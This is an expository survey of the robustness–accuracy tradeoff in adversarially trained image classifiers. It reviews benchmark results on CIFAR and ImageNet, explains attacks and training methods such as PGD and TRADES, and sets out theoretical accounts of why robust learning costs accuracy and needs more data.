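# The robustness–accuracy tradeoff and the data needs of adversarially robust learning

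## What the tradeoff is and how large it is

Image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. This pattern is called the robustness–accuracy tradeoff. These classifiers also seem to need more training data. Since about 2018, researchers have disagreed about why the tradeoff occurs. Some think it is inherent in the images and labels, so no amount of data or better methods would remove it, while others attribute it to limited data and current training methods.

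Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and horse, and researchers keep 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures spread over 100 classes, so each class has fewer examples. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Standard and robust accuracy

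A CIFAR-10 picture of a horse is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose an adversary may raise or lower each number by at most 8, so that a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A person will usually still see the same horse, perhaps a little grainier, but an ordinary neural network may switch its answer from "horse" to "frog". Such a change is an adversarial perturbation, and the largest change allowed is the perturbation budget, ε. Researchers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so they write this budget as ε = 8/255. It is an ℓ∞ budget because it limits the change to each value separately. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares), so the adversary can concentrate it on a few pixels.

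Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and standard error is one minus that share. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, so a single successful perturbation is enough to lose an image. The two numbers can lie very far apart. RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, lists an ordinarily trained network at 94.78% standard accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the budget of 8/255. (The network is a WideResNet-28-10, a common design whose two numbers give its depth and width.)

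Ordinary training aims at a low expected loss, and robust training at a low expected worst-case loss. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the two quantities to minimise as

$$\text{standard:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

$$\text{robust:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

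Here x is an image, y its label, 𝒟 the distribution both are drawn from, θ the network's adjustable parameters, and ℒ a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The only difference is the maximum over perturbations δ of size at most ε.

A classifier's robust accuracy can't exceed its standard accuracy, because δ = 0 is always an allowed perturbation. The tradeoff is a comparison between two classifiers, one trained robustly and one trained ordinarily, on unmodified images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the CIFAR-10 model that now ranks first on RobustBench. It labels 9,368 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and 7,371 of those stay correct under attack. The difference of 1,997 images measures its remaining vulnerability. The model mislabels the other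 632 images even without an attack, and the size of the tradeoff depends on how many fewer errors an ordinarily trained network would make on the same test set.

### Training a robust classifier and testing it

No formula gives the maximum in the robust objective for a deep network, so an attack algorithm has to approximate it. Adversarial training, the main method, runs such an attack on each batch of training images to find perturbations that fool the current network, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Each update changes the network, so the attack has to run again for the next batch.

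The usual attack inside the loop is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a small random perturbation and repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\big)\Big).$$

At each step, the attack moves every pixel value a distance α in the direction that raises the loss, which is given by the sign of the gradient, then clips any change that exceeds the budget. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255, which without clipping could change a pixel value by 20/255, well over the budget of 8/255. The attack makes each training update take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their loss function is a common variant called TRADES, which has a weight that balances performance on unmodified images against performance under attack. Developers can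 adjust this weight to choose, within limits, how much standard accuracy to give up.

As in training, nobody can check every perturbation within the budget during testing, so testers run strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed on some of those images.

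The usual test of robustness is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from 2020 that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool. Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square changes square patches of the image using only the network's outputs. AutoAttack includes Square because some networks have gradients that mislead an attacker although the network is no harder to fool. Where that problem is absent, FAB and Square may add nothing. In the experiments of *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), they found no weaknesses that the two PGD versions had missed.

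A defence can score well on a fixed test because it happens to suit that test. The 2021 paper *RobustBench* therefore asked outside researchers for attacks tailored to particular defences, and its leaderboard shows a "best known" robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. These corrections can be large. The robust accuracy of one 2021 entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

### How large the loss is

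Papers on robust classifiers usually report a model's standard and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy that ordinary training would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary reference models, across four settings. Each gap in the table is a robust model's standard accuracy minus that of a reference model, averaged over the models in that setting, in percentage points.

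| Setting | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
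| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

The measured accuracy loss depends heavily on the baseline. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the mean loss is 12.0 points against the best ordinary model and 7.6 against an ordinary model of matching architecture. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 29.5 and 17.5. Besides lacking adversarial training, the best ordinary models (99.5% on CIFAR-10) have different architectures from the robust ones, and some models in that ranking first trained on hundreds of millions of outside images. The larger figure is relevant to someone choosing between a robust model and the best available model, but the matched figure is a better guide to the effect of adversarial training itself.

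The matched gap is still a rough guide. For about half of the matches (94 of 184), Bunzel found no published ordinary result for the exact architecture and used a related one as a proxy. For instance, Bunzel compares the large WideResNet-70-16 with a WideResNet-40-8 at 95.34%, which is lower than the 96.0% used for the much smaller WideResNet-28-10. Exact matches have problems too, because the baselines come from published papers and model collections rather than new training runs under one protocol. RobustBench's own ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 94.78%, more than a point below Bunzel's figure. Many of the strongest robust models on CIFAR-10 also trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images that their ordinary counterparts never had, so for those models the matched gap probably understates the accuracy lost to robust training.

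The averages also combine very different models, published between 2018 and 2024. The worst CIFAR-10 entry, 54.8 points below the best ordinary model in standard accuracy, is a small five-layer network built for provable guarantees. Four others have robust accuracies under 1.5%, so they gained almost no robustness for any standard accuracy they lost. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points in standard accuracy, about half the overall mean gap. Leading models have improved on both measures. The 2018 model from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that established PGD-based training, has 87.14% standard and 44.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 93.68% and 73.71% for the current leader.

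Bunzel names a different leader, a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.6% standard and 75.28% robust accuracy. It is the Bartoldson model plus an operator from *MeanSparse* (2024) that blocks small fluctuations of the network's internal features around their means. An attack adapted to that operator has since cut the robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without the operator.

Bunzel counts two robust models that beat their matched baselines, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and the other by 0.39 points on ImageNet. A third, also on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, is 0.17 points ahead, but Bunzel leaves it out of the count. These margins are small, and both CIFAR-10 comparisons use proxies for the baseline. Among exact matches in that setting, the best robust model is 0.84 points behind. With the ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, no robust model reaches its baseline.

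A cleaner comparison trains the same network with and without adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this on ImageNet with three sizes of one architecture and found a loss of about 10 points in standard accuracy. Later models trained on far more data appear to lose less, although how much less depends on the comparison. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues applied adversarial training from the start to CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned web images and can then classify photographs without having trained on the test's own categories. Their model reaches 74.8% standard and 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, and they describe the robustness as coming "at little-to-no cost in clean data performance". The ordinary CLIP in their comparison scores 76.6%, only 1.8 points more, but it is a smaller network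 trained on other data. In *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023), an ordinary CLIP-style model of the same size class as the robust model, trained on the same image collection, scores 81.8%, which is 7.0 points more.

The most robust ImageNet model in VanillaBench has 78.80% standard and 62.12% robust accuracy, but stronger ones exist outside it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained very large networks on about a billion web images and then on ImageNet. Their largest released model reaches 83.9% standard and 71.0% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is above the median of the ordinary ImageNet models in Bunzel's reference list (82.6%) but 7.1 points below the best of them.

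The CIFAR-10 record seems not to have improved since 2024. The RobustBench ranking had no newer entry in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still places the Bartoldson model first. Fewer submissions could partly explain this. New methods keep appearing, but often on smaller networks with much lower scores. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 86.65% standard and 50.59% robust accuracy.

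### Three questions behind one gap

A loss of seven or eight points on CIFAR-10 could have several causes, and people who argue about whether the tradeoff is "fundamental" often fail to distinguish them.

Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists depends only on the data distribution and the budget, not on how the classifier is trained. With a budget of zero, any accurate classifier is also robust. With a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, no such classifier exists, because the adversary can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than 10% on ten equally common classes. The dispute is about budgets like 8/255, where most images remain recognisable. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that their model misclassified, and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. The study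 was small, but it suggests that a perfect score at this budget is the wrong target, since "horse" is hardly the right answer for an attacked horse that now looks like a deer. A ceiling on robust accuracy does not imply a loss of standard accuracy, because a classifier could in principle reach the ceiling and still label every unmodified image correctly.

Even if a suitable classifier exists, a learner may need far more training examples to find it than to find an ordinary classifier with the same standard accuracy. With enough examples, adversarial training on current networks may still settle on a worse classifier.

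The main explanations of the tradeoff differ. Tsipras and colleagues construct a distribution on which no classifier is both robust and highly accurate, even with unlimited data. Schmidt and colleagues focus on the number of training examples, while Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to finite data combined with how learning algorithms select among the classifiers that fit it. A good classifier may exist even when training fails to find one, and proving that it exists does not provide a way to train it.

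Some of the loss in standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 seems to come from the methods used. The most robust single network on RobustBench has 75.22% standard and 42.66% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, has 83.08% and 41.80%. Its standard accuracy is almost eight points higher and its robust accuracy less than one point lower, although RobustBench flags it as using extra data, which may account for part of the gain.

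## The view that the conflict lies in the data

If accurate classification depends on features that an adversary can reverse, a robust classifier has to ignore those features and will make more mistakes. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial problem with this tradeoff and proved that no classifier avoids it.

### A problem with no accurate and robust classifier

The problem has two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

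$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The weak features are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, while the sign of any single weak feature matches it only 51.2% of the time. The average of the weak features is much more informative. It has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that reports its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

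Now suppose an adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.06. The adversary can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature, which moves their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y and leaves the averaging classifier right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which combines all the features, has about 99.95% accuracy without the attack and less than 1% under it.

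One might hope for a compromise, say 99% standard and 90% robust accuracy. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues rules this out. If ε is at least 2η, then

$$\text{standard accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is also 95%, which a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves.

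The proof relies on two kinds of input that have the same distribution. The first is an attacked input with label +1 whose strong feature is also +1, as it is for 95% of positive inputs. The attack shifts its weak features so that they are centred on −0.03. The second is a rare unmodified input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrongly +1, and its weak features are also centred on −0.03. No classifier can distinguish the two, so it must predict +1 equally often on both. That prediction is correct for the attacked input and wrong for the unmodified one.

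The 19% comes from a count over 10,000 inputs, of which about 9,500 have a strong feature that matches the label and 500 have one that doesn't. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy makes 100 errors. It is most robust if all 100 are among the 500 mismatched inputs, where its error rate is then 20%. Under attack, it is then right on 20% of the 9,500 matched inputs, which is 1,900, or 19% of the total. Errors on matched inputs would add far less robustness, because they correspond to correct answers under attack on only the 500 mismatched inputs.

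This argument does not depend on the form of the classifier or on a training set, so the bound holds for a network of any size, even with unlimited data. But it requires p to be less than 1, because if the strong feature always matched the label, a classifier could use that feature alone and be perfectly accurate and robust.

Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed training a linear classifier in this setting, with a slightly larger η. Ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training puts zero weight on every weak feature and gives standard and robust accuracies of p. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) contains a related theorem for simplified transformers that learn a task from the examples in their input. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training can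 leave these transformers' standard error a fixed amount above the Bayes-optimal error.

One objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust, so a suitable classifier for photographs must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people are insensitive to. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that people mislabel some attacked images. Tsipras and colleagues add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may still get their accuracy from brittle features, which robust training would take away. This second reply would explain why today's networks lose accuracy, but it concedes much of the view, because the loss would no longer be a property of the data alone.

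### Non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a general definition of the two kinds of feature. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation:

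$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho>0\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In the worked example, the strong feature's correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.84 under attack. The correlation for the average of the weak features starts higher, at about 0.95, but falls to −0.95.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features by slightly perturbing each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelling the image with that class. For example, a picture of a dog, invisibly perturbed towards "cat", was labelled "cat". The whole training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns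 that also predict the class of unmodified photographs.

They also tried to remove these patterns. For each training image, they took an unrelated image, adjusted its pixels until a robust network's internal features matched those of the training image, and gave the result the training image's label. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a network with some robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and found much less robustness at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, where ordinary training on the altered images gave 2.0% robust accuracy and adversarial training gave 61.6%. They conclude that the altered images still contain non-robust features. They also found that many of the smallest successful perturbations exploit quirks of one network and barely affect others trained in the same way, so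 non-robust features do not account for all adversarial examples.

The relabelling experiment is good evidence that non-robust features exist in real images and that networks use them. But the theorem's tradeoff also depends on a limit on the robust feature, which cannot give more than 95% accuracy in the artificial problem. A network's success with non-robust features is little evidence of how well a classifier could do without them.

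The accuracies that Tsipras and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 in 2018 are ambiguous in the same way. As the training budget rose from 0 to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, standard accuracy fell from 92.20% to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%. This drop would be expected if a larger budget made more features unusable, but a training method that works poorly at large budgets could also produce it.

### Errors near the decision boundary

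Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, approached the conflict through the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. They split robust error (one minus robust accuracy) into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{standard error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that a perturbation of size at most ε can move across its decision boundary. The leading CIFAR-10 model, for example, has a standard error of about 6% and a boundary error of about 20%. The equation holds for every classifier and doesn't imply a tradeoff by itself, since both terms could be zero.

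Standard error and robust error can both be zero only for some data distributions, as a toy example of Zhang and colleagues illustrates. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into alternating negative and positive strips of width ε. With ε = 0.1 there are ten strips. The Bayes-optimal classifier follows the strips and makes no mistakes on unmodified inputs, but every input is within 0.1 of a strip with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible, but it is also wrong on half of the unmodified inputs. The labels have no noise, unlike those in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, and the conflict arises because the classes touch.

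TRADES, the loss function behind the leading CIFAR-10 model, comes from this decomposition. Neither error is differentiable, so Zhang and colleagues replace both with smooth substitutes:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on unmodified inputs. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on an input and on its worst perturbation, whatever the correct label is. This pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The adjustable weight is β, which the paper writes as 1/λ.

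On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), a small network trained with the weight β set to 0.1 had 91.31% standard and 26.53% robust accuracy. The figures were 87.01% and 44.68% at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. The first increase in β raised robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowered standard accuracy by about 4, while the second raised robust accuracy by only about 6 points and lowered standard accuracy by about 5. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, raising β over the same range lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point. These results come from one method and one network per dataset, and a better method could achieve higher robust accuracy at the same standard accuracy.

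### Are real classes too close together?

The classes overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' problem and touch in Zhang and colleagues' problem. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes of real images also overlap or touch. They used four datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad groups of ImageNet classes). In each, they measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images with different labels, first within the training set and then between test and training images.

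| Dataset | Budget ε | Twice the budget, 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of training images, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels. All the distances exceed 2ε, the farthest apart two images can be and still be perturbed into the same image. The smallest distance is 3.4 times that threshold on CIFAR-10 but only 1.5 times on SVHN.

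Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart and perturbations are smaller than r. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member, where a class includes every input that could occur, not only those in a dataset. If an input x from class A is perturbed to x′, then x′ is less than r from class A. Every member of another class is at least 2r from x, so by the triangle inequality it is more than r from x′, and the classifier still assigns x′ to class A. If all CIFAR-10-like images were as far apart as those in the dataset, an attacked image would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other.

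Yang and colleagues use this to answer Tsipras and colleagues, whose artificial distribution is not separated. Its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its other features are normally distributed, and therefore unbounded, so inputs from the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. The theorem also requires a perturbation budget of at least 2η, whereas budgets in practice are much smaller than the distances between images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff in image classification is "not intrinsic".

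The measurements don't support so strong a conclusion, because a dataset drawn from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Two inputs with opposite labels differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest of 10,000 such differences. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest pair with opposite labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, compared with a threshold of 0.12. A classifier could therefore be perfectly robust on that sample. But the theorem would still apply to new inputs, on which a classifier with 99% standard accuracy would have at most 19% robust accuracy.

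The comparison of budgets has the same weakness. In the theorem, the class averages differ by 2η in each weak feature. This difference is 0.06 in the worked example, while individual inputs are more than 4 apart. A budget can be much smaller than the distance between images and still large enough to reverse the average differences that a classifier relies on. The measurements are stronger evidence against the striped example, because a large sample from it would contain many close pairs with opposite labels.

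Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers all possible images, while they measured only actual ones. They argue that if close images from different classes exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy on those sets should still be possible. To demonstrate this, they included the test images when training networks and reached 100.00% standard and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This shows that a standard network can represent a robust labelling of those images, but not that it would be robust on new ones.

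Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that real classes do overlap. Some photographs have no certain label, such as one that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. They estimate this uncertainty and use it to calculate an upper limit of 67.49% for certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where "certified" means that a proof shows no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. They too have to infer the overlap from a finite dataset, so their estimate doesn't settle the matter either.

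A recent theorem suggests that any conflict should shrink with the budget ε. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider classifiers of any shape and data whose class densities vary smoothly near the Bayes-optimal boundary. They prove that the boundary of the most robust classifier lies within a distance proportional to ε of the Bayes-optimal one if that boundary is smooth, and proportional to √ε if it may have corners. They describe the contrasting result of Tsipras and colleagues as limited to linear classifiers, but the proof of that result given above has no such limit. The two results differ because the data in Tsipras and colleagues' result include a strong feature with only two possible values, which has no smooth density.

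A small shift in the boundary can also cause many errors when there are thousands of features. In the worked example, inputs with a misleading strong feature typically lie about 0.025 from the Bayes-optimal boundary, less than half the perturbation budget. Classifying by the strong feature alone puts them on the wrong side and lowers standard accuracy by nearly five points.

### From existence to learning

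Even if real classes are separated, nobody can build the classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof. It requires the distance from an image to the nearest possible horse image, but a learner has only a few thousand examples of horses. A new horse image may be closer to a training image of a frog than to any of those examples.

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of the tradeoff in training. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network had 100.00% accuracy on the training images and 93.81% on the test images. Their adversarially trained network had 99.84% and 83.51%. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images, a much larger gap. The network had enough capacity to fit its training data robustly, but most of that robustness did not carry over to new images.

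Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training, helped somewhat. On SVHN, it raised a TRADES network's standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, while an ordinary network with dropout had 96.66% standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate robust network with dropout reached 86.43% standard accuracy, more than 7 points below the ordinary one. Yang and colleagues expected better architectures and optimisation to close the remaining gap, but the gaps in Bunzel's comparison show that this had not happened by 2024.

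Separation alone doesn't guarantee that a better method would succeed with networks of practical size. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that roughly N × d parameters are enough to fit N separated training points robustly, where d is the number of input values. But for some separated distributions, low robust error on new inputs requires a network whose size grows exponentially with d. This is true even when a straight line (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) separates the classes, which makes ordinary classification easy. If the data vary in only k independent ways, the required size grows exponentially with k instead, so the network may be far smaller. These are worst-case results, and photographs may require much smaller networks.

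The number of training examples can be an obstacle too. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied problems in which some linear classifier is perfectly accurate and robust. With n examples, a standard algorithm has an expected error of order 1/n on unperturbed inputs. But for every learning algorithm, some of these problems leave an expected robust error of at least order d/n, where d is the number of input values, so the data needed for robustness can grow in proportion to d. This dependence on d disappears when the classes are further apart than robustness requires, by a margin that is not too small relative to the spread of the data.

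## Why robust accuracy needs more data

A learner with too few examples may be unable to find a robust classifier even when one exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a simple problem in which the two classes are overlapping clouds of points.

### Two Gaussian classes

Each input consists of d numbers, and the labels y = +1 and y = −1 are equally common. An input is the class mean plus random noise:

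$$x = y\,\theta+\sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The vector θ has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1, and the noise level σ is of order d^(1/4). The learner has to estimate θ from labelled samples.

Suppose d = 10,000, each entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5, so the noise in each feature is five times the signal. Someone who knew θ could classify by the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩, the sum of the features weighted by the entries of θ. The score y⟨θ, x⟩, which is positive when the answer is right, has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 500. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.25 can lower it by at most 0.25 × 10,000 = 2,500, which leaves the mean 15 standard deviations above zero. This classifier is therefore almost perfect with or without the attack, so the data lacks the conflict between robustness and accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues built into theirs.

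A learner with n samples can replace θ with the label-weighted sample mean, w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The worst attack on this classifier moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. The prediction survives if

$$y\langle w,x\rangle>\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 .$$

With the numbers above, a typical draw of the training samples gives these approximate results:

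| Samples | Average score | Standard deviation | Loss under attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 10,170 | over 99.9% | about 47% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,840 | 7,330 | over 99.9% | about 93% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,350 | 5,380 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

One sample is enough for ordinary classification because the errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel when they are added up. They don't cancel under attack, because the adversary can push each feature in whichever direction does harm. With one sample, the average absolute weight is about 4.1, compared with 1 for θ, so most of the attack's effect comes from noise in the weights. Averaging four samples halves the noise and roughly halves the attack's effect.

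More samples do not lower this learner's standard accuracy. The example explains why robust accuracy can be far lower than standard accuracy, but it doesn't yet explain why adversarial training makes networks less accurate on unmodified images.

### A bound for every algorithm

Schmidt and colleagues proved that one sample suffices for a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability, when σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). For a robust error of at most 1%, the sample mean needs on the order of ε²√d samples. (This holds for budgets up to 1/4. Below a budget of about d^(−1/4)/4, one sample is still enough.) No algorithm can do much better, however much computation it uses:

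$$n\le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{expected robust error}\ \ge\ \frac12\Big(1-\frac1d\Big)$$

A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of one half. The two bounds differ only by constants and a factor of log d.

The proof draws the entries of θ from a standard normal distribution. After n samples, the best estimate of θ is its posterior mean, μ = n/(σ² + n) × w, where w is the sample mean. Given the training data, a new positive input is normally distributed around μ and a new negative input around −μ, with the same spread. If no entry of μ is larger than ε, an adversary can subtract μ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, and any classifier trained on the n samples is wrong half of the time on average. The largest entry of μ is about √(2 log d)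 × √(n/(σ² + n)), so the attack stays within the limit ε until n reaches the order of ε²σ²/log d. Since σ² is of order √d, this gives the bound.

The adversary in Tsipras and colleagues' model also made two kinds of input indistinguishable, but it could reverse the true class averages, so more data didn't help. Here the adversary only erases what the learner has found out about θ. As samples accumulate, μ approaches θ, and the attack stops working because most entries of θ are larger than the adversary's budget.

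The bound describes how the number of samples needed grows with dimension, and it is weak at moderate dimensions. In the worked example it doesn't rule out learning from a single sample, so the table describes only the sample-mean learner. With ε = 0.25 and σ at half of d^(1/4), the bound doesn't rule out learning from one sample until d reaches a few million, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that the bound might not hold for real images, because the noise could be smaller than in the model or a learner could have prior knowledge that suits images, such as a network design that treats neighbouring pixels alike.

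*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* shows the same gap in simplified transformers of any fixed depth. To come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, these models need one example in their input for standard prediction and on the order of √d examples for robust prediction.

### Binary features and real images

How much extra data robust learning needs depends on the kind of data. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each feature matches the pattern 60% of the time, and a linear classifier learned from one sample again has over 99.9% standard accuracy. But its average score is only 400, and an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by 2,500, so its robust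 accuracy is practically zero.

Rounding every feature to +1 or −1 before classification removes the problem for ε below 1, because attacks that small can't change a feature's sign. With this step, a classifier trained on one sample has robust accuracy equal to its standard accuracy. Linear classifiers without this step still need on the order of √d samples, up to a logarithmic factor, at the values of ε where they can be robust at all.

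MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so they resemble the binary model. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to an MNIST network, it needed far fewer images to become robust. The same kind of layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where intermediate colour values matter.

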